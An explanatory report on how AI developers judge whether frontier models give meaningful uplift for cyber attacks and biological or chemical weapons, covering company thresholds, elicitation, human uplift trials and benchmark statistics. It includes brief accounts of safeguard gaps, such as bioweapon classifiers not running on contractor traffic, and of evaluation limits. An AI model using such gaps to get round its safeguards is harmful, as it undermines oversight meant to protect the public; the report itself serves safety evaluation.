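# Whether frontier language models give serious help with cyber attacks and science, and how to tell when an older model has reached its limit

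## What counts as uplift, a threshold and a model's limit

Frontier language models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, can write software, find flaws in it and explain laboratory methods. These abilities can help people defend computer networks or attack them, and develop vaccines or weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve AI companies that published safety frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. In such a framework, a company typically sets in advance a level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are required. When a new model arrives, the company and outside evaluators have to judge whether it has reached that level, and whether the previous model already had.

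Two OpenAI models from 2026 illustrate the problem. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, the second-highest level on its scale for cyber attacks (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026), and on 1 September it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, the top level (*Path to Astra*). If both models attacked the same simulated network and only Astra broke all the way through, the result would show that Astra has the ability, at least in simulation. It would show much less about Sol, which might lack the ability or might have needed ten more attempts. The two runs also wouldn't show how much better a human attacker would do with either model, and the safeguards exist because of that attacker.

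### Uplift, and compared with what

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the best help they would otherwise have. If *p₁* is the share who succeed with the model and *p₀* the share who succeed without it, evaluators can report the difference, *p₁ − p₀*, or the ratio, *p₁ / p₀*.

The ratio between two success rates can be large when the difference is small, and the reverse. In an invented example, 1,000 people with some technical training attempt a hard task with only the internet, and 2 succeed. Another 1,000 have the model as well, and 10 succeed. The ratio is 5, but the difference is only 0.8 percentage points, and 990 of the 1,000 people with the model still fail. On an easier task, the model might raise the number of successes from 400 to 600, a ratio of only 1.5 but a difference of 20 percentage points.

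Which number matters depends a good deal on how many attempts there will be. A difference of 0.8 percentage points means 0.4 extra successes if only 50 people ever try the hard task, but 40 if a program makes 5,000 attempts on 5,000 machines. Computer attackers can often fail and try again with little loss, while a failed experiment uses up materials and weeks of work, so the same small difference can have quite different effects in the two fields. The size of the harm matters too. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, and at that scale even 0.4 extra successes is a lot.

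The answer also depends on the baseline, meaning what the comparison group is allowed to use. In the same example, suppose nobody succeeds without help, 2 in 1,000 succeed with the internet, 8 succeed with the internet and last year's model, and 10 succeed with the internet and the new model. The new model multiplies successes by five compared with the internet alone, but only by 1.25 compared with last year's model, and a trial of this size could not reliably distinguish 8 from 10. No ratio can be calculated against the group with no help, because none of them succeeded. The comparison with the internet is the one to use when deciding whether the new model needs safeguards, while the comparison with last year's model shows what the new model's release changed.

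Companies tend to fix the baseline at a past date. For biology and chemistry, OpenAI compares a model with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". For novel weapons, the baseline in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This makes sense because, if evaluators compared each model only with its predecessor, a developer could go from harmless to dangerous in ten small steps and never record a large one. But two successive models can both be well above a 2021 baseline, so a finding that the new one gives "meaningful" help doesn't show whether the old one did too.

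The thresholds also depend on who is using the model, and the "novice" in these policies has some technical training. OpenAI means anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as its example. A trial in which complete beginners fail therefore does not settle whether the model would help the people the thresholds describe. Experts need less help, but they can get more out of a weak model because they can tell a good answer from a bad one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, compared its members' cyber thresholds in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). It found that they mostly concern low-skilled attackers and generally leave out highly skilled, well-funded groups, who may be able to do the most damage.

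"Uplift" needs a broader meaning when a model works without a human. There is no person whose performance could improve, so evaluators measure the model's own success rate. The attacker gains by saving labour and by being able to go after more targets at once.

### The thresholds in the companies' own words

A capability threshold is the written level itself. OpenAI has two in each field, High and Critical. A model at High needs strong safeguards before release, and a model at Critical needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. Anthropic describes one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, usually called CB-1 (as in *CB Threat Models*), and another for novel ones, usually called CB-2 (as in ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*). The Google DeepMind wording below comes from the Forum's comparison, which covers only cyber.

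In the table, a zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maintainers don't know about. An exploit is a working method of using a flaw to make a system do what an attacker wants. A "hardened" target is a well-defended one.

| Developer and level | Cyber | Biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either because it can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or because it can automatically find and exploit software flaws that matter in real operations | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with 2021 tools, "that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats" |
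| OpenAI, Critical | The model develops "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems with no human intervening, or carries out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from a high-level goal alone | The model can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or, connected to equipment, can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat "without human intervention" |
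| Anthropic, CB-1 | Does not apply (CB stands for chemical and biological) | The model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Does not apply | The model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now stands in the way of novel weapons, so that a well-resourced team no longer needs "one of a small number of world-leading specialists" |
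| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1, in the Frontier Model Forum's comparison | The model "provides sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Outside the comparison |

The thresholds are not interchangeable. OpenAI's High for biology and Anthropic's CB-1 are similar, since both concern known weapons and people with modest training. OpenAI's Critical and Anthropic's CB-2 both concern novel weapons, but Critical concerns an expert, while CB-2 concerns a team, for instance one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. CB-2 also specifies the scale of harm, which must be comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse. In cyber, OpenAI's High concerns volume, while Critical concerns novelty and independence. A model could let a criminal group run far more ordinary attacks than before without coming close to Critical.

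The thresholds depend mostly on terms such as "meaningful", "significantly", "sufficient" and "reasonably hardened", which have no agreed measure. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers must use their own judgement about what counts as significant. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, argues that the High cyber level is vague, that the Critical level is extremely high, and that a model might boost human attackers enormously before it "automates" anything. On vagueness in general, Anthropic argues that the field moves too quickly for a company to specify in great detail beforehand which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a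 threshold. That seems fair, but it means that a company's announcement of a crossing is a judgement about evidence, and two companies with the same test results could reasonably announce different things.

Companies also revise the wording of their thresholds, which makes model generations harder to compare. The version history of Anthropic's policy (Anthropic, 2026) lists a change to the novel-weapons threshold on 26 May 2026, made to track the danger better. ConductAtlas describes the older wording as focused on help to moderately resourced, expert-backed teams, and reports that Anthropic regards the change as a clarification. That may be right, but a model that Anthropic assessed in April and one it assessed in June were held to different wording. The table gives the version in force from 8 July 2026. Anthropic's entry in the Forum's comparison, on enhancing or automating sophisticated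 destructive cyber attacks, predates the policy's complete rewrite of 24 February 2026, so it is not evidence of the company's current position.

OpenAI's wording dates from 15 April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI still applied the 2025 definition of Critical to Astra. It also still used the level names in November, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra, rated Critical for cyber and High for biology and chemistry, according to *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (InfoCity, 2026).

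OpenAI keeps a second document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with three numbered tiers. The top two repeat the High and Critical wording almost exactly, but the harm it covers is much smaller, at more than 50 deaths or 1 billion dollars of losses from a single incident.

A developer can declare a threshold met because of models that do not yet exist. Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two of the company's documents on it. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the report on tests and safeguards published with the model), dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. In a stock-market filing the next day, it declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models. The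 two statements are compatible because Anthropic counts expected as well as observed acceleration.

### Why a benchmark score is not uplift

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and developers use benchmarks heavily because they are easy to repeat on every model. A common cyber benchmark is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed system and retrieves a hidden piece of text as proof. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27 percent on such an exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November. OpenAI responded by planning as though each coming model could reach High. Its definition of High doesn't include a benchmark score, so no score could have settled whether a model had reached that level.

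A benchmark of this kind measures the model working alone, with no comparison group, on tasks chosen partly because their answers can be checked. To measure uplift, an evaluator also needs to know how people do on the same tasks without the model, and whether those tasks are the ones that hold attackers up. A rise from 27 to 76 percent gives attackers little if they already manage that step easily, while a rise of five points could matter a great deal on a step that limits them.

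A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Mathrubhumi (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on a test called ExploitBench. Later models cannot score higher on that test, even if they are more capable.

A score alone also leaves out cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a gain of 9 percentage points over GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific tasks done on the command line, at less than a third of the cost. The lower cost may matter more than the higher score to a user on a fixed budget, who can now make three attempts for what one used to cost.

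### Elicitation and ruling out

How well a model does in an evaluation depends on elicitation, the work of getting its best performance through prompts, tools, time and repeated attempts. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and said that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in steps before answering or taking the best of several tries. It thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and methods may bring out more later.

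One verified success is therefore enough to show that a model has an ability, but ruling out the ability requires failure under every reasonable kind of elicitation, with enough attempts for the failures to be informative. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, ten failures in a row exclude only success rates above about 26 percent, because a model with a 26 percent success rate would fail all ten attempts about one time in twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). A hundred failures in a row exclude rates above about 3 percent.

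While models are weak, evaluators can use easy tests to rule out harder abilities, because a model that cannot do a textbook exercise surely cannot do the real thing. Passing an easy test doesn't show whether a model has the harder ability, as OpenAI acknowledges about its own routine tests. This method therefore stops working as models improve and start to pass all the easy tests. Something similar has already happened with Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

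If a developer cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it can take the cautious course and treat the model as if it has. OpenAI reports having done so. Being unable to rule this out is easy to confuse with believing it, and OpenAI has said both about Astra. On 7 August 2026 it could not rule out that Astra was at Critical, and by 1 September, after more tests, it believed that Astra was.

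### Four results from comparing two generations

A generation here means a model release compared with the one it replaces. When both models attempt the same task, there are four possible results.

If both models fail, the result shows only that neither solved the task under those conditions. They may share a limit, but a faulty task that nobody could solve or a bad set of tools would produce the same result. The evidence for a shared limit is stronger if a skilled person has solved the task under the same rules. Even then, evaluators cannot tell how close either model came unless they also scored the intermediate steps.

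If only the new model succeeds, there is real evidence of a gain, and the older model's limit appears to lie below the task. How far below it appears to lie depends on the number of attempts. Suppose, with invented rates, that the older model succeeds on 5 percent of attempts and the newer one on 50 percent. If each gets five attempts, the newer model will succeed at least once in 97 percent of tests, and the older one will fail all five times in 77 percent. The evaluators will therefore most likely report that only the new model can do the task. Yet someone who made 20 attempts with the older model would succeed at least once 64 percent of the time, because 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

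That calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which they may not be, because a model with a fixed blind spot will fail the twentieth attempt for the same reason as the first. It also assumes that failures set the user back very little and that the user can recognise a success. Both assumptions are plausible for someone testing an exploit on a private copy of a program, but much less plausible for an intruder on a watched network or a novice in a laboratory who cannot tell why an experiment went wrong. If engineers built and tuned the tools around the newer model, part of the measured gap between the models also comes from the tools.

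If both the older and newer models succeed, the ability is not new. Any concern about it dates from the older model's release or earlier, and the test cannot show that the newer model is more dangerous. The newer model may still be faster, cheaper or more reliable, which evaluators can check by counting successes over many runs. This result matters most when the older model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run its trained parameters, because its developer cannot take it back.

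The remaining possibility is that the older model fails at first and then succeeds with more attempts, better tools or human help. The first failure was then due to inadequate elicitation, and the model's limit is higher than that failure suggested. The newer model reduces the money, time or skill needed for the task, and that reduction can be large. If the older model needed an expert to choose the right approach at one difficult step, it was useful to experts and perhaps useless to novices, so a newer model that manages the step alone changes who can do the task. Evaluators have to record exactly what the human contributed, because a step supplied by an expert isn't evidence of what the model can do.

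A model's limit is the best it could do on a task with any reasonable elicitation. Tests don't reveal this limit directly in any of the four. Successes can only raise the estimate of it. Failures make a higher limit less likely, by an amount that depends on how many there were and how hard the evaluators tried.

### The models

The table lists the main models in order of release. OpenAI announced and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, US time, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

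| Model | Developer | Release |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI | July 2025 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | First half of 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Before August 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | November 2026 (system card dated 9 November) |
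| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 17 November 2026 |

GPT-6.1 Astra is missing because OpenAI held it back to allow more time to meet its safety standards (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026), so GPT-6.2 Astra directly replaced GPT-6 Astra. In the GPT-6.2 generation, Astra is the top model and Sol is the cheaper one for everyday work. A comparison between a Sol and an Astra may therefore reflect differences in both generation and product line.

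## How developers decided that models had reached biological and chemical thresholds

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each put a model under stronger biological safeguards, two months apart. Both companies said they could no longer be confident that their models were unable to help a novice build a weapon, though neither claimed to have demonstrated this ability.

### Claude Opus 4 and the planning trial

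In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections only to Opus 4. These protections include classifiers (programs that monitor conversations and block weapons-related content) and tighter security against theft of the model's parameters. The threshold that called for them was a predecessor of CB-1 that also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote in *Activating ASL3 Protections* that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the protections, and that it might remove them if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

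The most direct evidence came from a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

| What the group could use | Average score | Ratio to control |
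|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic considered a ratio of 2.8 or less acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more a significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it "sufficiently close" to the limit that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. That judgment seems right, given how small the groups were. If the ±13 is the standard deviation among about nine people per group, a rough 95 percent interval for the ratio runs from 1.8 to 3.6, which extends well above 2.8.

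No model could have reached the upper line, a ratio of 5, because the control group scored 25 percent and even a group of perfect plans would have scored only four times as high. By this measure, the trial could only place a model below the threshold or leave the question open.

The ratio of 2.53 means that people with Opus 4 wrote plans that earned more marks. But every participant made critical errors, so none of the plans would have worked, with or without Claude. Anthropic describes text-based trials as "substantially weaker proxies" for real scenarios, which also involve practical skill, materials and persistence, and says it is unsure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the world.

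The rest of the evidence was mixed. Biosecurity specialists at Deloitte questioned Opus 4 over three days and found substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, but also errors that would have stopped many real attackers. On automated tests, the model did much better than its predecessors at long virology tasks but no better on questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was more confident that Opus 4 fell short of the next level, ASL-4, which concerned help to state programmes. Its evidence included a report from one outside expert, who tested the model for two days and found it about as capable as its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

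Anthropic's Jared Kaplan described the trial results to TIME. The magazine's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports a "significantly greater" level of performance than with Google search or earlier models. The comparison with search comes directly from the trial. The comparison with Sonnet 3.7 is weaker because its ratio of 1.53 came from an earlier round of testing and a revised rubric. Still, few companies had a comparable trial. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one for Anthropic and none for the six other developers it covers, including OpenAI.

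### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent combines web research, a remote browser and a tool for running code. OpenAI treated it as High for biology and chemistry in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (17 July 2025), while conceding that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition. OpenAI chose this classification because its previous models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and it believed that several recent gains, though each looked minor, could together take a model past the threshold. This reasoning is sensible, but it depends on knowing roughly where the threshold is, which OpenAI had not measured.

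The evidence came mostly from experts testing the model. OpenAI asked seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a version without safeguards. On average, they rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They judged it close to a specialist on tasks that needed only knowledge, but it did worse when it had to operate tools. They expected the largest benefit for graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience. They also found errors that could lead a semi-experienced person to waste months of work and thousands of dollars.

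SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, compared the agent with o3, an earlier OpenAI model. It found the two roughly equal except on tasks that required gathering and analysing many sources, where the agent did better. On ten very hard questions of that kind, the agent answered four correctly and o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio chose those ten partly because o3 usually failed them, so the gap is a poor estimate of the average difference between the models. The comparison shows that the gain came from search, which matters for a threshold defined by comparison with the tools of 2021.

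None of these exercises had a control group. The experts estimated how much the model would help other people, but nobody measured how those people did with and without it. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, acknowledged the lack of definitive evidence in Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025). OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card uses almost identical wording about the reasoning version of that model.

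### From "cannot rule it out" to "act as if it were so"

Both companies relied on an argument that can be set out in steps:

1. If a model has the threshold ability and its developer releases it without stronger safeguards, it could contribute to a catastrophe.
2. The available tests don't show that the model lacks the ability.
3. So there is a realistic chance that the model has it.
4. The safeguards would prevent a good part of the expected harm, and they cost little by comparison.
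5. So the developer should apply them now.

The conclusion that safeguards are needed can be correct even if the model probably lacks the ability. Let *p* be the probability that the model has it, *L* the expected harm that the safeguards would prevent if it does, and *C* their cost. Applying the safeguards is worthwhile when *pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C/L*. If *C* is $50 million and *L* is $10 billion (both figures invented), the safeguards are worthwhile when *p* is above 0.5 percent.

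The weakest step is from 2 to 3. A developer that ran no tests couldn't rule out an ability either, so failing to rule one out may reflect poor tests rather than a capable model. The step also needs some positive evidence. For Opus 4, people with the model wrote clearly better plans than people without it. For ChatGPT agent, the evidence was mainly expert opinion and improvement over o3.

The main objection here comes from Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, which concludes that existing tests are not strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. The tests arguably miss the physical obstacles that sceptics consider decisive, and Epoch AI thinks settling this probably requires studies of people doing physical work. The public can therefore learn little about what the model can do from a precautionary announcement.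 Epoch AI still considers Anthropic largely justified in activating its protections, because the tests do show that the danger is plausible. These judgements are consistent, because acting on a small probability takes much less evidence than claiming that a model has an ability.

The reply to the objection is that waiting for proof would be worse, because a convincing trial takes months and people can use a released model in the meantime. Anthropic adds that acting early let it develop and refine the protections before it needed them. *Risky Business*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), praises OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent as the kind of precaution that new technologies require. There is also some evidence that the threat is not just hypothetical. WDBO reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had found unnamed actors trying to use its models for research that could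 have led to biological weapons. Such attempts support premise 1, but they don't show that the models made a difference.

Other critics think the companies acted too late. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that developers create a false sense of security by giving too much weight to tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to put into words. They conclude from conversations with three models from 2024 that those models could already guide a motivated user. If they're right, Opus 4 was not the first model to need the protections. But they judged the accuracy of the instructions without having novices try to follow them, and the companies' evidence has the same gap.

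Premise 4 is easier to check, and it held up less well than Anthropic intended. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on traffic through the company's human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms, though this does not mean that anyone took advantage of the gap.

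The argument is also hard to reverse. By June 2026 Anthropic was prepared to classify a strong new model as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary", and no realistic test was likely to provide such evidence. A CB-1 label on a 2026 model therefore mostly indicates what safeguards it has.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the second threshold

By then, finding that a new model had reached CB-1 was close to automatic, and the difficult judgement was whether it had reached CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos 5 for vetted users and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards, for everyone else. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called the CB-2 finding "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It also expected the model to speed up well-resourced expert teams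 working on a novel weapon and to "materially increase their chances of success".

These statements are consistent because reaching CB-2 requires a model to replace world-leading specialists across the whole job, from design to deployment. Speeding up a team that already has such a specialist doesn't count. For CB-1, it was enough that Mythos 5 gave specific, usable information on known weapons, which saved even experts a lot of time.

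The strongest sign that models could replace specialist knowledge came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with a language-model expert for 16 hours to devise a way of protecting a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the two-person teams had a specialist in plant disease, and three had a general microbiologist. Independent graders ranked two of the three generalist teams above every specialist team on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

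Anthropic takes this to suggest that Mythos 5 cancelled the specialists' advantage. That may be true, but the exercise can't show it. If all six teams were equally good and chance decided the ranking, generalist teams would still take the top two places one time in five. And because all six teams had the model, nobody knows how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. The graders also estimated the time saved without watching anyone do the task unaided.

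The trials closer to weapons work were small too. Five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models, drafted catastrophic scenarios. They reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but scrutiny revealed critical gaps in every plan. In a chemical trial, seven PhD chemists worked with the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift, though three people is a very small control group.

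Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short because of the kinds of mistakes it made. The model combined and extended published knowledge well but rarely came up with good new approaches. It often proposed complicated designs when simpler ones were more likely to work. Its first plans were optimistic, and reviewers repeatedly made it withdraw them. It also recovered poorly when they pointed out its errors. A world-leading specialist is valuable largely for the judgement to avoid such mistakes, so these mistakes are relevant to the definition.

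The line between CB-1 and CB-2 is defined clearly enough, but the evidence doesn't settle which side Mythos 5 is on. Anthropic thinks that replacing world-class experts "may now be possible in a few areas", but no rule sets how many areas would be enough to cross it. Anthropic also expects better prompting and tools to correct some of the model's weaknesses, such as inventing citations and losing track of constraints in long sessions, so those weaknesses may come more from elicitation than from the model's limit.

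The late-May change to CB-2's wording probably mattered too, because Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 under the new version. The old version focused on help to expert-backed teams, so it would have been much harder to place a model that materially raises an expert team's chances below that threshold.

Anthropic also handled uncertainty differently at the two levels. Doubt was enough for it to treat the model as over the CB-1 threshold, but at CB-2 it weighed the evidence and concluded, despite considerable doubt, that the model was under the threshold. It still took some of the CB-2 precautions. Fable 5 has additional classifiers that restrict frontier biology research and pass blocked requests to an older model, and vetted scientists can apply for fuller access. These safeguards hinder legitimate users more than those for CB-1 do, because the work they block overlaps with ordinary advanced research.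 They also do little against theft, and Anthropic thought that a determined, highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of obtaining the model's unrestricted biological abilities.

Later system cards in 2026 kept this division. On 30 June Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited uplift. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, describes that model as no more capable overall than Fable 5. On 1 September Anthropic again found, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2.

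An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that this model probably falls short of CB-2. It criticises the finding for depending on the subjective judgement of what may be fewer than ten experts, three of them for chemical weapons. It also estimates that human participants had two to ten times the model's resources on one automated design task, so the model's score may be too low. Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological findings, although it had given outsiders a version of the model to test for other risks.

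### Outside testing and a numerical rule

Independent testers also face difficulties, as SecureBio's work on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows. SecureBio had two pre-release versions of the model from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the external biological content filter switched off. GPT-5.5 beat the human experts on all four of SecureBio's question-and-answer tests, though earlier OpenAI models had already done so on three of them. On a series of protein-design tasks, the model refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little about its ability. Some refusals still contained part of the answer, so counting refusals would not have measured safety well either.

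Three SecureBio scientists also spent about 22 hours in open conversation with the two versions. They found that the model usually withheld practical detail but discussed concepts and research directions. They thought this probably limits how much it helps novices, but that an experienced person could still use it to identify bottlenecks and choose design tools. Anthropic said something similar about Mythos 5 two months later. Both assessments rest on expert judgement, and another panel might have reached a different conclusion.

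*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing some of this judgement with a rule fixed in advance. The team, mostly from Amazon and the rest from Nemesys Insights, tested an unnamed pre-release model on planning tasks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. None of the 527 participants had more than limited training, defined for biology as at least one relevant college course but no completed degree in the field.

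The team divided participants into three groups. Group A planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. Group B planned once without the model, and Group C planned once with it. "Generative" uplift, the advantage of Group C over the first-day plans of Groups A and B, measures how much the model helps someone start from nothing. "Revisionist" uplift, Group A's improvement from the first day to the second, measures how much the model helps someone improve an existing plan. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

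The core finding of "material uplift" requires a difference on at least one measure of plan quality that is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, after correction for multiple comparisons, and is at least 10 percent of the measure's range. Both conditions must hold for generative and revisionist uplift. An overall positive finding also requires the model to pass further tests, such as whether experts rate its instructions as expert-level and whether the plans seem likely enough to succeed.

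Only the radiological plans showed material uplift. The biology plans showed none, even though experts rated 19 percent of the model-assisted plans as containing expert-level instruction. Expert-level instruction therefore does not guarantee a measurably better plan. Amazon added safeguards against the radiological uplift, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when the team repeated the tests.

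The rule has its own weaknesses. Group B did not return for a second day, so revisionist uplift includes whatever people would have gained from another day's work without the model. The rule partly makes up for this by also requiring generative uplift. The 10 percent condition is based on an absolute difference, so it would miss a rise in the chance of success from 1 to 5 percent, even though that is a fivefold increase in the chance of something very dangerous.

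Developers can set numerical limits and still disagree about how much uplift is too much. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, Sonnet 4 raised the average score by 17 points and Opus 4 by 38. Both increases would have been large enough to meet Gupta and colleagues' condition on size, at least for plans written from scratch, but both models stayed within Anthropic's own limit of 2.8 times the control score. Anthropic's trial also allowed some comparison between models, which was an advantage over Gupta and colleagues' larger study. That study compared the model only with public tools, and would have needed a fourth group, using an older model, to find out what the new one added.

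## What newer models can do on biology tests that older ones could not

Human trials rarely include a group with an older model. Benchmarks make that comparison much easier, because evaluators can put the same questions to every model they can still run. Ellison, Lee and colleagues used such results to examine what AI can do now that it could not do before in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, which the US think tank RAND published in August 2026. ("Dual-use" biology could serve either medicine or weapons.) They concluded that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative. Other tasks still separate the models, and recent gains are mostly in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter for real-world risks.

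That is more worrying than a general rise in scores, because the models improved on tasks that might help an attacker. But the link between those tasks and an actual attack is still theoretical.

An average score can hide this pattern. Suppose a benchmark has 80 easy questions that every recent model answers correctly and 20 hard ones. If the older model scores 82 and the newer one 90, the rise looks modest, but the older model answered only 2 of the hard questions correctly and the newer one answered 10. Evaluators have to look at individual questions to find such changes.

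### Item response theory

Ellison and colleagues did this with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, together with a taxonomy for interpreting the tasks. In the usual version, each model has an ability, *θ*, and each question has a difficulty, *b*, and a discrimination, *a*, which is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The chance that a model answers correctly is

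*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 percent. It rises towards 100 percent as ability increases beyond difficulty, and it rises more steeply when *a* is larger.

Analysts start with a grid of right and wrong answers, with a row for each model and a column for each question, then find the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the grid most probable. The scale has no natural zero, so they usually set the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. An ability of 2 therefore shows where a model stands relative to the others in the data, not how dangerous it is.

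As an invented example, suppose an older model has an ability of 1, a newer one has an ability of 2, and every question has a discrimination of 2. On a hard question with a difficulty of 1.5, the exponent for the older model is −2 × (1 − 1.5) = 1, so its chance of answering correctly is 1 / (1 + *e*), or about 27 percent.

| Question | Older model (*θ* = 1) | Newer model (*θ* = 2) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
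| Easy (*b* = −1) | 98.2% | 99.8% | 1.6 points |
| Hard (*b* = 1.5) | 26.9% | 73.1% | 46.2 points |

On 100 easy questions, the newer model would average about 1.6 more right answers than the older one, and chance typically moves that gap by about 1.4. On ten hard questions, it would average 4.6 more, and chance would move the gap by about 2. The ten hard questions therefore give better evidence of a difference than the 100 easy ones. A question can also be too hard to show a difference, since at a difficulty of 5 both models would fail more than 99 percent of the time.

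Discrimination matters most when a question's difficulty is close to the model's ability, as *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) also notes. If the hard question had a discrimination of 0.2 instead of 2, the two models' chances of answering correctly would be 48 and 52 percent. Ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key can make the curve this flat, because a more capable model then has little advantage.

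Evaluators can often drop most of a benchmark's questions and lose little information. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory to 192 models and eight benchmarks of safe behaviour. For several benchmarks, they needed only about ten questions, chosen to suit the model being tested, which cut the cost of evaluation by 97 to 99 percent.

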